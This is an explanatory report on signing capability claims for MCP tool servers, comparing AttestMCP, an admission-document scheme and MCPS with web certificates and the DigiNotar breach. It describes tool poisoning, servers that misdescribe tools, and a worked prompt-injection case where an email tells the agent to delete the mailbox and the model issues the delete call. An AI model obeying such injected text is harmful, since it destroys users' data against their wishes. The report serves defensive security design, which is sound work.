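# Signed capability claims for AI tool servers and the lessons of web certificates

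## What does a certificate prove, and what do AI tool servers prove today?

A signed capability claim is a statement, digitally signed by some authority, of what a piece of software can do or which data it may handle. The idea concerns AI agents, which are applications where a language model takes actions as well as writing text, such as searching a mailbox or updating a database. Agents take these actions through outside programs called tool servers. Each tool server gives the agent a list of the functions it offers, and in most cases no independent party has confirmed that the list is accurate.

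A related problem arose on the web in the 1990s. A browser that connects to a bank's address needs a way to check that the machine at the other end belongs to the bank. The solution was the certificate, a signed document that binds a cryptographic key to a name. Organisations known as certificate authorities (CAs) sign these documents after checking facts about the applicant. Since 2025, several researchers and engineers have published designs that extend this arrangement to tool servers, so that an authority would vouch for a server's abilities as well as its name. Web certificates have a long record, including some bad failures, which is the obvious source of evidence on how such designs might fare. A certificate proves less than many people assume, however, so that record needs to be read with care.

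### Keys and signatures

Digital signatures rely on pairs of keys. The owner keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who wants it. The owner can use the private key to compute a number called a signature for any document, and anyone can use the public key to check that the signature fits the document. The check fails if one character of the document changes, and nobody should have a practical way to make a signature that passes without the private key.

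In RSA, one of the oldest signature schemes still in use, the public key consists of two numbers, n and e, and the private key is a third number, d. The signer runs the document through a hash function, which condenses it into a short fingerprint h, and then computes the signature s = h^d mod n, the remainder when h^d is divided by n. The checker computes s^e mod n and compares the result with the fingerprint of the document they have. For example, if n = 33, e = 3, d = 7 and the fingerprint is 4, the signature is 4^7 mod 33 = 16, and 16^3 mod 33 gives back 4. Anyone who can factor 33 into 3 and 11 can work out d, so real values of n run to more than 600 digits. Real schemes also pad the fingerprint before signing it.

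A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular private key signed the document and that the document has not changed since. It does not show that the document is true, since a false statement can be signed and verified in the same way.

### The certificate and the chain

Certificates exist to show who owns a public key, because the key alone does not. The web uses a certificate format called X.509. *RFC 5280* (Cooper, 2008), one of the numbered documents that set the internet's technical standards, specifies how certificates in this format should be structured and how software should check them.

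A certificate has a few main fields. The *subject* is the party that the certificate is about, though a website's domain names are now listed in an additional field, the subject alternative name. The *issuer* is the authority that signed the certificate. The certificate also contains the subject's *public key* and two *validity dates*, which mark the start and end of the period in which it is valid. A true-or-false value, the *CA flag*, determines whether the subject may sign certificates for others. If certificates had no such flag, the owner of a hobby site could use the site's ordinary certificate to sign a new one in the name of a bank. The issuer's signature covers all of these fields.

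Certificate authorities seldom sign website certificates with their most valuable key, the root key. They keep it offline and use it to certify an intermediate key for daily signing. A typical chain therefore has three certificates: a root, an intermediate and the website's own. The website's server sends the browser the last two. The browser's maker has already included the root certificate in the software.

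A browser validates certificates from the root downwards. It accepts the root's key without further proof, which makes that key a trust anchor. The root certificate also carries its own signature, but this proves nothing, since anybody can sign a certificate for themselves. The browser then uses the root's name and public key to test the next certificate down.

The browser makes four checks on the intermediate certificate. The signature must verify under the root's key, today's date must fall between the two validity dates, the issuer field must match the root's name, and the issuer must not have revoked the certificate (declared it invalid before its expiry). Browsers have found the revocation check hard to make reliable. Because another certificate comes below this one in the chain, the browser also checks that the intermediate is allowed to sign certificates. Its CA flag must be true,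 its list of permitted key uses, if it has one, must include signing certificates, and the chain must not be longer than any limit set higher up. If every check passes, the browser uses the intermediate's name and key in place of the root's to check the next certificate.

The website certificate then goes through the same four checks, this time against the intermediate's name and key. It doesn't need permission to sign other certificates, because there are none below it in the chain. If any check fails, the whole chain is invalid.

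Two steps remain, both outside the chain algorithm. The browser compares the address the user asked for with the names in the website certificate, because a valid certificate for another site does not identify this one. The server must also show that it holds the matching private key, because certificates are public and anyone can copy one. In TLS (Transport Layer Security, the protocol behind addresses that begin with https), the server does this by signing part of the opening exchange of messages, which someone with only a copy of the certificate could not do.

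When every check passes, the browser has confirmed that it reached a machine holding the private key for a certificate that an accepted authority issued for bank.example. How much this proves depends on what the authority checked. For the most common type of certificate, the authority checks only that the applicant controls the name. It gives the applicant a random value, the applicant places it in the domain's DNS records or in a file on the site, and the authority checks that it is there. Some certificates also name a legal organisation whose papers the authority has inspected.

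A certificate does not show that its holder is honest or competent. A fraudster who registers a domain that looks like a bank's controls that domain, and can get a valid certificate for it without lying to the certificate authority. A real bank with badly maintained software can get the same kind of certificate as one that maintains its software well.

### What a tool server sends to an agent

Most of the signing designs are for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to tool servers. The AI company Anthropic introduced it in November 2024. In July 2026 the project behind it counted close to half a billion downloads a month of its main development kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). In MCP, the host is the application that runs the model. Inside the host, a component called a client manages the connection to each server.

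Suppose a user asks an agent to find last month's invoices from a plumber, and the host is connected to a tool server for mail with two tools, search and delete. Under the current specification, set out in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the host asks the server for its tool list. The server replies with an entry for each tool, containing a unique name, a description in ordinary language, and an input schema, which is a machine-readable description of the tool's parameters. For search, those might be a sender and a date range. An entry may also include a display title, icons, an output schema, and annotations, which are optional properties describing how the tool behaves, such as a hint that it is read-only.

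The host gives the model these entries along with the user's request. The model reads the descriptions, picks search and fills in the parameters. The host sends the call, and the server runs it and returns the messages it finds. If the model had picked delete, the specification's recommendations would matter. A person should be able to refuse any call, and applications should ask for confirmation. Because the wording is "should", a host that never asks goes against advice but doesn't break a rule.

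In ordinary software, a programmer reads the documentation once, tries the function, and writes code that calls it. In this exchange, the model reads the tool descriptions afresh and acts on them, often with nobody watching. Suppose the mail server's owner describes search as a tool that finds messages and changes nothing, but the code behind it also keeps a copy of every message it finds. The tool list and the results would look the same as those from an honest server.

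Clients must treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, a rule already in the November 2025 revision (Model Context Protocol, 2025). To apply it, a host needs some way to tell which servers deserve trust, but the protocol does not provide one. Model Context Protocol's overview of the specification says that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level" and leaves them to the people who build hosts and servers. Even a server's name is weak evidence, because two servers may report the same one.

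### Four questions about one server

"Can the host trust this mail server?" runs together four questions that have different answers and different mechanisms behind them.

When a host connects to a remote server, TLS uses the chain of certificates described above to verify that the host reached the address it meant to reach. Many tool servers instead run on the user's own computer, where the host starts them as local programs. These have no address to verify, so the useful question is where the program came from.

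MCP uses OAuth to check whether a user may use a server. OAuth is a standard that lets someone log in to a service and permit another program to act there on their behalf. The program receives a token and never sees the password. MCP's authorization rules apply to connections over HTTP, the web's protocol, and not to locally run servers. OAuth keeps strangers out of the user's accounts, such as a mailbox, but gives the user no assurance about the server that holds the token.

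*Has anyone approved this server?* An employer may keep a list of permitted servers, or a marketplace may have checked a server before listing it.

A server can have a valid certificate, a well-built login and a listing in a reputable catalogue, and still misdescribe its tools. A tool described as search-only might do more than search, and a server that claims to be fit for confidential mail might send that mail elsewhere.

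Web certificates prove control of an address, which is easy to test by checking whether the random value appears on the domain. Testing whether a description matches a program's behaviour is harder, because someone has to inspect the program or watch it run, and the result can change with the next release.

### Who gets in: the access question

The Model Context Protocol has progressed most on access control. The first version, in November 2024, required no authentication. A March 2025 revision added OAuth, and later revisions tightened it. The current specification dates from 28 July 2026, and the project's target for the next is 30 March 2027. The July revision requires clients to check which authorization server a login response came from, if the response identifies one, and not to reuse one authorization server's credentials at another. These changes all concern access, and the release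 announcement doesn't mention signatures over a server's tool list.

Practice lags well behind the specification. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched for tool servers on the open internet using FOFA and Shodan, two search engines that index connected machines. They queried for strings typical of the protocol and found 28,715 candidate endpoints. They then sent each one the protocol's opening handshake, and 7,973 answered as live MCP servers. Two researchers checked a random 100 of these by hand and found that only one was not an MCP server.

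Of the 7,973 servers, 3,233 (40.55%) offered their tools to anyone without authentication, 2,428 (30.45%) used OAuth, and 2,312 (29.00%) relied on a fixed token or key. The first figure probably overstates the risk, because most of the open servers in a random sample were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data. But one was a company's internal customer database, from which any visitor could have taken more than 5,000 records with names, telephone numbers and addresses.

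The second half of the study examined the quality of the OAuth logins. The researchers needed servers with *dynamic client registration*, which lets an unknown program register itself automatically, because they would have had to register by hand with each of the others. Of the 2,428 OAuth servers, 1,118 advertised this feature. The researchers then removed 387 duplicates, 32 that turned out to need no login, 573 that they could not test (316 of them behind company access controls) and 7 that behaved abnormally, which left 119.

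On these they ran a tool that reconstructed each login from the network traffic, looked for nine types of flaw, and in some cases sent altered requests to see whether the server would accept them. The tool raised 379 alerts. After manual checks 325 stood, and every one of the 119 servers had at least one confirmed flaw. (The counts for the nine types add up to 335, so one of the published figures is slightly off.)

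The most common weakness by far was in registration, where 114 servers let an anonymous program register any return address, so the result of a user's login could go to a stranger. At 81 servers, a program could omit or weaken the one-time secret that links the start of a login to its end. At 72, the consent page did not show users where the result would go. The researchers reported their findings to the operators, and nine of the flaws were listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

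All 119 servers in the study had a flaw, but they made up only about 5% of those with OAuth, and the selection favoured the feature that failed most often. The 96.6% with registration flaws is therefore not a rate for tool servers in general. The search engines also miss servers behind company firewalls, which may be better run or worse. The study does show that a sound specification had not produced sound logins, even where operators had taken the trouble to build a login. The July revision has since deprecated dynamic client registration in favour of a method that identifies a program by a document at a web address, though the old method still works for now.

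Zhou and colleagues also assumed that the server itself was uncompromised, because they were studying how an outsider might gain access to a user's account. The mail server that secretly copies messages could therefore have passed all nine of their tests. They did not measure false or malicious descriptions, but they cite an earlier survey that found tool poisoning, harmful instructions placed in a tool's description, in 5.5% of 1,899 servers.

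### Who has approved the server

MCP's official registry, a public catalogue of servers that was still in preview in 2026, is the closest thing the protocol has to a central authority. It checks nearly the same things about a publisher as a certificate authority checks about a website's owner.

Each entry has a name that ties it to an account or a domain. A publisher who logs in through GitHub, a site where programmers keep code, gets names that begin with io.github and the account name. Only an owner of a GitHub organisation can publish under the organisation's name. A publisher with a domain gets names that begin with that domain in reverse, so the owner of example.com publishes under com.example. According to the Model Context Protocol's instructions for publishers, the publisher proves control of the domain by generating a pair of keys, placing the public key in the domain's address records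 or in a file at a fixed place on the site, and signing a timestamp with the private key when logging in.

The system already includes a signature, but it covers the time of a login. The server's description and capabilities, which the registry can also store, are the publisher's own claims. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* gives the aim as "to ensure that servers come from their claimed sources". The registry leaves security scanning to the sites that host the code and the marketplaces that copy its entries, and host applications are meant to use those marketplaces rather than the registry itself. The registry's maintainers can take down a malicious server by hand. A registry entry therefore establishes who published a server, much as a web certificate establishes who controls a name, but it doesn't require anyone to have inspected the tools.

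These simple checks can also fail. A 2026 entry in GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Modelcontextprotocol/Registry package* describes a flaw in the registry's software that, under certain conditions, let it accept one type of package without checking ownership.

Some companies go further with the servers they distribute. Docker (2025) ties each server it builds for its catalogue to one recorded state of the source code, so that users can trace what they are running. The product in Stacklok's *From unknown to verified* uses signatures to accept only packages that came from the expected code repository by the expected process. Both methods are useful against a swapped or altered package. But if the original description was misleading, these checks will still confirm that it is authentic.

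### Whether the claims are true

The adopted Model Context Protocol (MCP) has no provision for signed capability claims. A tool definition in the current specification has no field for a signature. By late November 2026 the project's list of accepted and final proposals had nearly fifty entries, and none of their titles concerns signing server descriptions. The official extensions in *MCP Extensions* cover authorization, user interfaces, long-running tasks, skills, events and server cards. Server cards are the most relevant because they describe a server and a host can fetch them before connecting, but their stated purpose is discovery.

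Metere (2026), in *Attested Tool-Server Admission*, argues that MCP standardises the exchange of messages "but not trust" and proposes a scheme to supply it. Sharif's Internet-Draft, a type of document that anyone may submit to the internet's standards body, proposes signatures over tool definitions. When a Security Interest Group formed in June 2026, Model Context Protocol's *Security Charter* listed Metere's scheme as a draft, SEP-2809, and tasked the group with working out requirements for "signed assertions" and "trust roots". A later version of the charter keeps that task in the same terms. SEP-2809 was not among the accepted proposals in November.

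The June agenda also has an item with no owner, on whether capability declarations are "hints or contracts". This question needs an answer before any question about cryptography. Suppose a server declares that its search tool never writes data. If the declaration is only a hint, a host may use it to arrange a menu but has no grounds for complaint if it is false, and an authority that signed it would be vouching for very little. If it is a contract, somebody has to define what counts as breaking it.

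On the project's regular timetable, proposals must be final about two and a half months before a release, so a signing scheme would have to be final by mid-January 2027 to be part of the March specification. It could arrive sooner as an extension, but extensions are off unless a developer turns them on.

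## How would a signed capability claim work?

In two designs published in the first half of 2026, an authority would sign a short document about a tool server, and a host would check the signature with a key it already trusts before relying on the server's own claims. AttestMCP, from January, certifies which broad kinds of MCP feature a server may use, while Attested Tool-Server Admission, from May, certifies how sensitive the data sent to a server may be.

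### AttestMCP's capability certificate

AttestMCP addresses a weakness that *Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) found in the first version of MCP. When a server connected, it declared its capabilities, which in MCP are broad classes of feature. These included tools, *resources* (files and other data that the host can read) and *sampling* (sending the host a prompt for its model to complete). The host had no independent source for checking the declaration. The specification also did not require the host to enforce it, so a server that had declared only resources could still send sampling requests later. None of the three host applications that Maloyan and Namiot examined marked sampling prompts as coming from a server.

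The proposed remedy is a capability certificate. The published example has six fields: the server's name, its list of capabilities, the authority that issued the certificate, the times of issue and expiry, and the authority's signature. The example certificate is for a server that handles files, lists resources and tools as its capabilities, and expires 365 days after issue. If this server sent a sampling request, the host could see that sampling was not on the signed list and refuse.

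The list is coarse. The mail server described earlier has two functions, search and delete, and both count as tools. A certificate for that server would list "tools", which would cover both functions and any the owner added later.

The sample claim binds a name to a list of capabilities but, unlike a web certificate, contains no public key. So anyone who had seen the claim could present it, unless some other step tied it to the machine at the other end of the connection.

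The *authenticated message* may be meant as that step. AttestMCP would add a block to every MCP message containing the server's name, the time, a random value called a nonce, and an HMAC. An HMAC is a fingerprint computed from the message and a secret that both sides hold. The receiver repeats the calculation with its own copy of the secret and gets a different result if the message has been changed. The two sides must first agree on a secret, but Maloyan and Namiot do not explain how, or how the secret relates to the certificate. An implementer would have to fill the gap, probably by putting a public key in the certificate. An HMAC also proves less than a signature. Either side could have computed it, so it would not settle a later dispute between the mail server's owner and a user over whether the host had sent a delete command.

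The time and the nonce guard against replay, where someone records a valid message and sends it again. The client rejects any message that is more than 30 seconds old or that repeats one of the last 1,000 nonces from that server. These limits suit ordinary use, but a server that sent more than about 33 messages a second would push nonces out of the client's memory before the messages they came with expired.

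The extra work takes little time compared with a language model's response, which Maloyan and Namiot put at 500 to 2,000 milliseconds. They measured a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per message when the client had to validate a certificate, and 2.4 milliseconds when it had already stored the result.

### How publishers would prove who they are

An authority has to know who is requesting a signature before it signs. In AttestMCP, a commercial publisher would prove control of a domain by adding a record to its DNS entries, which is the usual test for a web certificate. Many open-source publishers have no domain, so they would instead link the certificate to their account on a package registry (a public library from which programmers install code), and the authority would verify the maintainer's identity. Makers of host applications would run the authorities and recognise one another's certificates.

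Both routes establish who published a server, and neither requires the authority to look at the code. This matters because of how malicious servers reach users. In Maloyan and Namiot's own survey of 127 installation guides, the largest category, at 34%, was packages with names almost identical to those of well-known ones. Someone who registers a misspelt name owns that registry account, and so could pass the account check. The identity check might deter some of them, since they would have to give a name.

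### Permissive, prompt and strict modes

No server has an AttestMCP certificate at the start, so a host that required one could not connect to any server. The design therefore has three modes. In permissive mode, the default during migration, the host accepts an unsigned server and warns the user. In prompt mode, the user must confirm before the host connects. In strict mode, the host rejects every unsigned server.

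In the first two modes, an attacker who sits between host and server could strip out the certificate so that a signed server looks like an old unsigned one. AttestMCP counters this by pinning. Once a server has presented valid credentials, the client records this and warns the user if the server later appears without them. Pinning cannot help the first time a user installs a server, because the client has no earlier record of it. Maloyan and Namiot also expect that if most servers stay unsigned, users will stay in permissive mode and lose most of the benefit.

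Two other parts of AttestMCP do not depend on certificates. The host would label sampling requests with the server they came from, and it would ask the user before passing data from one server to another. Some of the design's measured benefit may therefore come from these parts rather than from signatures.

MCP has since deprecated sampling in its July 2026 revision, and the Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts the project, advises developers to stop relying on it in new work. *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* (Siddique, 2026) describes how the same revision removed the opening handshake in which servers declared their capabilities. The weakness that AttestMCP was built around is therefore partly disappearing, and an updated version of AttestMCP would have to send the certificate some other way.

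### The admission document

Metere's design arose from a plan to connect Enclawed, a security-hardened gateway for AI agents, to Google's servers for Gmail, Calendar and Drive. The obvious way of connecting them would have given the model every function the servers offered, including any that deleted mail. Metere instead separated the decision to deal with a server at all from the decision about which of its tools to call. A signed document helps the host make the first decision, while a list kept by the host determines which tools it should call.

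The server publishes the document at a fixed path on its own site, so any host can find it. The document is written in JSON, a plain-text format of named fields. The required fields are the version of the format, the server's identity, its publisher, its software version, its clearance level, a list of capabilities, the identifier of the signing key, and the signature. "Capabilities" has a narrower meaning here than in AttestMCP. The list must contain the entry "mcp-server", which prevents a signed document of another kind, such as one for a software extension, from being used in place of this one.

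Two more fields are optional. One lists the sites where the document is valid. The other records how far the producer has verified the server, for example "tested". This field is the closest the document comes to evidence about the server's behaviour, but the host does not use it in any of its checks.

The clearance level is a position on an ordered scale. The default levels are public (0), internal (1), confidential (2), restricted (3), restricted-plus (4) and SCI (5), an American intelligence term for tightly compartmented information. A server at level s meets a required level r when rank(s) ≥ rank(r), so a server cleared for confidential data may receive internal data but not restricted data. Organisations can use other scales, and the one for hospitals has special levels for health records. The document has no field for which scale it uses, so the signer and the host have to agree on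 that beforehand.

Metere specifies in detail how a host verifies a level, but not what a signer should examine before granting one. Web certificate authorities, by contrast, have a defined test for control of a domain. A signer who clears a mail server for internal data might have inspected its code for a month or only read its privacy policy, and the signed claim would look the same either way.

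### Signing the document

A signature is valid for only one exact sequence of bytes, but software can write the same data in more than one way. *MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) gives the example of the number 1.0, which JavaScript writes as 1 and Python as 1.0. A signature made over one version would fail on the other. In the admission design, the signer and the host therefore first put the document into a standard form, with the fields in alphabetical order, the members of each list sorted, and the signature field left out.

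The signer then signs this text with Ed25519, a newer signature scheme than RSA that uses much shorter keys. Signing happens offline, so the private key never needs to be on the tool server, and someone who broke into the server could not use the key to sign a new document.

The host keeps a list of trusted keys, which Metere calls the trust root. Each entry has a public key, the levels that the key may vouch for and, optionally, an expiry date. The stricter version of Enclawed locks the list at startup, so that nobody can add a key while the agent is running. The key that signed the document must itself be on the list, so there is no chain of certificates like the one a browser follows. Metere expects organisations to replace the sample keys with those of their own signers. An employer would then vouch for servers to its own staff's agents, which is closer to a list of approved suppliers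 than to a public certificate authority.

### The eight checks

Before it admits a server, the host fetches the document and runs eight checks in order, stopping at the first failure:

- (a) The document is readable and its capabilities include "mcp-server".
- (b) It has a key identifier and a signature.
- (c) The identifier matches a key on the host's list.
- (d) That key has not expired.
- (e) The host allows that key to vouch for the level in the document.
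- (f) The signature fits the document.
- (g) The level is at least as high as the host requires.
- (h) If the document lists the sites where it is valid, the host is connecting to one of them.

A server must pass all eight checks, so their order affects only which failure the host reports and how much work it does before reporting it. Metere, however, describes the order as relevant to security.

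After a failure, the strict version of Enclawed refuses the connection, while the open version issues a warning and lets the host continue, much as AttestMCP's permissive mode does. Both versions record every decision in a log where each entry includes a fingerprint of the one before, so an auditor can detect a deleted or altered entry.

A server that passes still cannot do anything until the host has an entry for it in a separate register. The entry contains the server's address, the level it needs, and a closed list of tools. At every call the host repeats the clearance check and looks for the tool's exact name on the list. If the name is missing, the host refuses the call before sending anything over the network, even if the server has advertised that tool.

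### One mail server, four attacks

Suppose a company's mail server runs at mail.example and offers search and delete tools. The security team has signed a document that clears the server for internal data and lists mail.example as the only valid site. The company's host trusts the team's key for the public and internal levels, and requires the internal level for this mailbox. The host's tool list for the server contains only search.

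Normally, the host fetches the document and checks that it is readable, marked for an MCP server, and signed. The signing key is on the host's list, has not expired, and is authorized for the internal level. The signature is valid, the server's rank of 1 meets the required rank of 1, and the connection is to mail.example, so the host admits the server. When the model calls search, the host finds it on the tool list and sends the call.

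Suppose an attacker writes a false document for a different server. If the attacker invents a signature and gives the identifier of the team's key, the document passes the first five checks but fails at (f), because the attacker does not have the private key. If the attacker signs with their own key and gives that key's identifier, the document fails at (c), because the host does not know the key.

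A second attacker takes the genuine document and changes "internal" to "confidential", hoping to receive more sensitive data. The document fails at (e), because the host trusts the team's key only for data up to internal. If the host also trusted that key for confidential data, the document would pass (e) but fail at (f), because the level is part of the signed text. Because of (e), the host would also reject a document for confidential data that a team member had signed, by mistake or otherwise, even though the signature would be valid.

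A third attacker copies the genuine document, unaltered, to a server at another address. The copy passes checks (a) to (g) because the document is correctly signed and marked internal. It fails check (h) because the other address is not on the document's list of sites. The design recommends that the security team fill in this list but does not require it, and if the list were empty, the copy would pass all eight checks. An earlier version of the software lacked check (h), which Metere added after hostile test inputs exposed the problem. Check (h) also relies on the web's own certificates. The document does not contain the server's public key, so the host needs TLS to establish that it is really connected to mail.example.

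The fourth attack uses prompt injection, where text that reaches the model as data makes it act against the user's wishes. An email in the mailbox contains an instruction to delete everything, and the model follows it and issues a delete call to the host. All eight checks correctly pass, because this is the genuine server at the right address with the right clearance. The host then refuses the call because delete is not on its tool list. The signature does not prevent this attack, and the host would have sent the call if the company had put delete on the list.

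The same is true of the Gmail case that led Metere to the design. Google publishes no such document for its Gmail server, so Enclawed skips the eight checks and relies on the tool list and a signed extension, installed on the host, that connects to Google's server. This may well be sensible, but the design's main practical example doesn't use its novel part, the signed claim about the server.

Servers that run on the user's own computer are a harder case because they have no website where they can publish the document. Metere also proposed having the server return the document during MCP's opening handshake. The July revision removed that handshake, so this part of the design also needs revising.

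### Signing the tools themselves

An Internet-Draft by Sharif comes closer to signing what a tool is supposed to do. It describes MCPS, a security layer that would wrap around MCP messages. Each agent or server would have a *passport*, which binds a public key to an identity and a web address. The AttestMCP sample does not include the key, and the admission document, unlike the passport, does not have to be tied to an address.

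MCPS also includes signed tool definitions. The author signs the tool's name, description and input format, together with the author's own web address. With a signed definition of search, a host could tell whether someone had rewritten the description since the author signed it.

Sharif grades connections from L0 to L4. L0 means no verification, and a self-signed passport never rates higher. At L1, an authority has signed the passport, and at L2, the host already trusts that authority's root key. L3 adds valid signatures on the tool definitions and a check that the holder controls the web address. L4 requires live revocation checks and a security audit by the authority. Of the three designs, only Sharif's, at L4, requires an authority to examine the software as well as its owner.

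The draft is at an early stage. Sharif published the first version in March 2026 and the second on 21 August, and the second expires on 22 February 2027 unless another version replaces it. The "Standards Track" label in its heading records the author's intention. It is an individual draft, so no working group of the IETF, the internet's main standards body, has adopted it. The IETF status page for the first version lists no responsible area director, the official who would steer a draft towards publication. A separate draft in the IETF's archive, on how agents find MCP servers, has a section on signing a server's manifest.

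### What the signatures cover

| | AttestMCP certificate | Admission document | MCPS tool signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom or what it identifies | The server, by name | The server, its publisher and its software version | The tool's author, by web address |
| Main content | Broad classes of feature | A sensitivity level | One tool's name, description and input format |
| Search and delete on a mail server | One entry, "tools", covers both | Neither appears; the host's list decides | Each has its own signature |

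None of these signatures shows that a tool does what its description says. The mail server that secretly keeps a copy of every message it finds could hold an AttestMCP certificate for tools, since it does offer tools. It could also hold clearance for internal data, and its search tool could be on the host's list. Its author could sign the misleading description of search. The host cannot see the copying because it would happen inside the server.

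The designers acknowledge this limit. Maloyan and Namiot exclude attacks by a server that has valid credentials but serves malicious content. Metere leaves misconduct within the permitted tools to other layers of defence. Sharif warns that a malicious operator can put a valid signature on a poisoned tool definition.

Part of the explanation is that signatures in the first two designs mostly cover permissions. "This server may receive internal data" is a decision that an organisation is entitled to make about its own data. The decision can be unwise but not false, and a signature is good evidence that it is genuine. "This tool searches mail and changes nothing" is a factual claim about a program. A signer has no special authority over whether it is true and would need evidence, such as an inspection of the code. A host that treats a signed factual claim like a signed permission will trust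 the server too much.

### What became of proposal 2809

Anyone can add the admission design to their own host today, because it changes no existing MCP message. Metere argues that MCP should still adopt it. If every vendor invents its own document format, a server's publisher has to produce a separate document for each vendor, and a host can't use a signed document written in another format. Only MCP's maintainers can make one format standard. Metere asks them to reserve the fixed path and to approve the fields and the order of the checks.

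The request became SEP-2809, which existed by 2 June 2026. SEPs, or Specification Enhancement Proposals, are the documents people use to propose changes to MCP. Model Context Protocol's June agenda for the Security Interest Group labels SEP-2809 a "draft". In May, Model Context Protocol's *Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs)* reserved that term for proposals that had a sponsor and were under informal review. The agenda names the author as champion but mentions no sponsor, so it may have used the term more loosely.

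In late November, Model Context Protocol's index listed only accepted and final proposals. It left out drafts and abandoned proposals as well as rejected ones, so this proposal's absence does not show that the maintainers turned it down.

Under Model Context Protocol's published rules, a proposal without a sponsor stays outside the formal process, and after 180 days the project marks it dormant and closes it. Proposal 2809 existed by 2 June, so it was due for closure by 29 November if no group had taken it up. Dormant does not mean rejected, and the author can reopen a proposal by finding a sponsor.

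Finding a sponsor takes some work. Working groups sponsor proposals, and the project's core maintainers do so only in exceptional cases. The Security group is an interest group, so it can help frame a problem but would have to start a working group to sponsor a solution. The proposal would then need a working prototype and votes from more than half of the core maintainers. If it changed how the protocol behaves, it would also need conformance tests before it became final. Metere already has running software and eleven test cases with their expected results, so the technical requirements look like the easier part.

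Adopting a standard format would also leave open whose signatures hosts should accept. Metere leaves the choice of trusted keys to each deployment. Every host could read the mail server's document, but only hosts with the signer's key on their lists would accept it.

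## What did the DigiNotar break-in show?

Every check described so far starts from a key the checker already trusts, so it is reliable only while nobody but the rightful signer can use that key. In the summer of 2011, an intruder gained use of such keys at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority whose root certificate was built into the main browsers. The intruder signed certificates for other people's websites, and one was used to spy on Google's users in Iran.

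DigiNotar began in 1998 as a venture of Dutch notaries. It sold certificates for websites, legally binding digital signatures, and Dutch government services. When the fraud became public, the company hired the security firm Fox-IT to investigate. *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011) gave a first account within a week. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) gave the full account a year later, after Fox-IT had copied the disks of 265 systems.

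### From break-in to exposure

The intruder got into DigiNotar's public web servers on 17 June 2011 and reached the inner network, where the company signed certificates, on 1 July. DigiNotar kept its signing servers in a room with a biometric hand reader, but the intruder reached them over the network. After a week of failed attempts, the intruder created the first rogue certificate on 10 July. The intruder also left a phrase in a script on one of the servers. Investigators had found the same phrase after the breach of another certificate authority, Comodo, in March.

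The intruder could get certificates signed without stealing a signing key. DigiNotar kept the keys in a separate hardware device that never released them unencrypted, and an employee had to activate each one with a smartcard and a PIN. But several of DigiNotar's certificate authorities issued their revocation lists automatically, and each list needed a signature, so their keys stayed active around the clock. Anyone who controlled the servers could send the device a certificate and get it back signed.

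On 19 July DigiNotar's staff repaired a routine test that compared new certificates with the company's office records. The repaired test revealed certificates that nobody had ordered. The company revoked 128 of them at once, 129 more on 21 July and another 75 on 27 July. It also consulted an outside security firm, and by the end of the month it believed it had contained the incident.

It had missed a certificate from 10 July that was valid for Google's sites. From 4 August somebody used this certificate to divert Iranian users on a large scale from Google to an impostor. Most browsers saw a valid certificate and raised no alarm. The impostor could probably read users' mail and capture the login cookies that open an account without a password. On 28 August a Gmail user posted details of the certificate on a Google support forum, and DigiNotar revoked it the next evening. (One line of the interim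 report puts the revocation on 29 July, but DigiNotar's own status service was still vouching for the certificate a month later.)

Hoogstraaten and colleagues concluded that the intruder had taken control of all eight servers that ran DigiNotar's certificate authorities. They counted at least 531 rogue certificates under 53 names, including Facebook, Skype, Twitter and the CIA. The true number may be higher, because the investigators recognised rogue certificates by their unlikely names, and one for an ordinary Dutch business would not have stood out.

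The number of victims is also uncertain. Browsers at 298,140 internet addresses checked with DigiNotar whether the Google certificate was still valid, and 95% of those addresses were in Iran. A sample of the rest consisted mainly of relays that hide a user's location. People can share an address or use several, and some older browsers never made this check.

### What went wrong inside DigiNotar

The signing servers stored their own logs, so the intruder could stop or alter them. On 2 July the log of the server for government certificates stopped for eight hours. Another log has a gap of six and a half hours just after the first large batch of rogue certificates. Suspicious entries were useful clues, but their absence did not rule out an intrusion. The logs also recorded each certificate's name but not the serial number DigiNotar needed to revoke it. For 198 of the 531 rogue certificates,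 investigators had a log entry but not the certificate itself, so DigiNotar could not revoke them individually.

DigiNotar relied on its certificate database for the July clean-up, but the intruder had deleted records there too. The company revoked 332 certificates in three batches. Fox-IT later found the same number of rogue certificates in the databases, which suggests that DigiNotar revoked every one it still had on record. The Google certificate was missing from the databases, and its serial number survived only in a deleted file that the investigators recovered. When the certificate surfaced in August, DigiNotar's staff searched their software for the serial number and found nothing, so they created a second certificate with the same number and revoked that.

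The fault that helped the attack most was in DigiNotar's status service. A browser can check whether a certificate is still valid by sending its serial number to the authority, which answers "good", "revoked" or "unknown". DigiNotar's service normally answered "good" for any number it had not revoked, including numbers it had no record of. This followed the standard of the time, but a user would naturally take "good" to mean that DigiNotar had issued the certificate and stood by it. The service answered "good" 654,313 times for the Google certificate.

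On 1 September, on Fox-IT's advice, DigiNotar reversed the service's default so that it returned "revoked" for every serial number missing from the company's records. This disabled rogue certificates that no one had found yet. But DigiNotar's software may have been able to issue a second certificate with the same serial number as a genuine one, and the service would have approved both.

DigiNotar also said nothing publicly about the break-in until the Google certificate had come to light. Its staff found a message from the intruder on 20 July, and on 28 July they found that someone in Iran had checked the status of a rogue certificate. The mass interception of Google's users began a week later. A public warning in July would have given browser makers time to act before most of the victims were exposed. Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) lists the failure to notify first among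 the reasons for dropping the company. Mozilla makes the Firefox browser, and 17 of the rogue certificates were for its add-ons site. When DigiNotar did publish a statement, the security company F-Secure commented that it raised more questions than it answered.

### The warning in Chrome

The Gmail user who raised the alarm was using Google's browser, Chrome. The rogue certificate passed all the ordinary tests, including the status check. But for Google's own sites, Chrome also checked keys against a built-in list of the ones it should expect, which is known as pinning. DigiNotar's key was not on the list, so Chrome blocked the page.

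Google's *An update on attempted man-in-the-middle attacks* (2011) describes DigiNotar as an authority that "should not issue certificates for Google", but the ordinary checks did not enforce that. A browser that accepted DigiNotar's root accepted its signature for any site, even if the site's owner had never dealt with the company.

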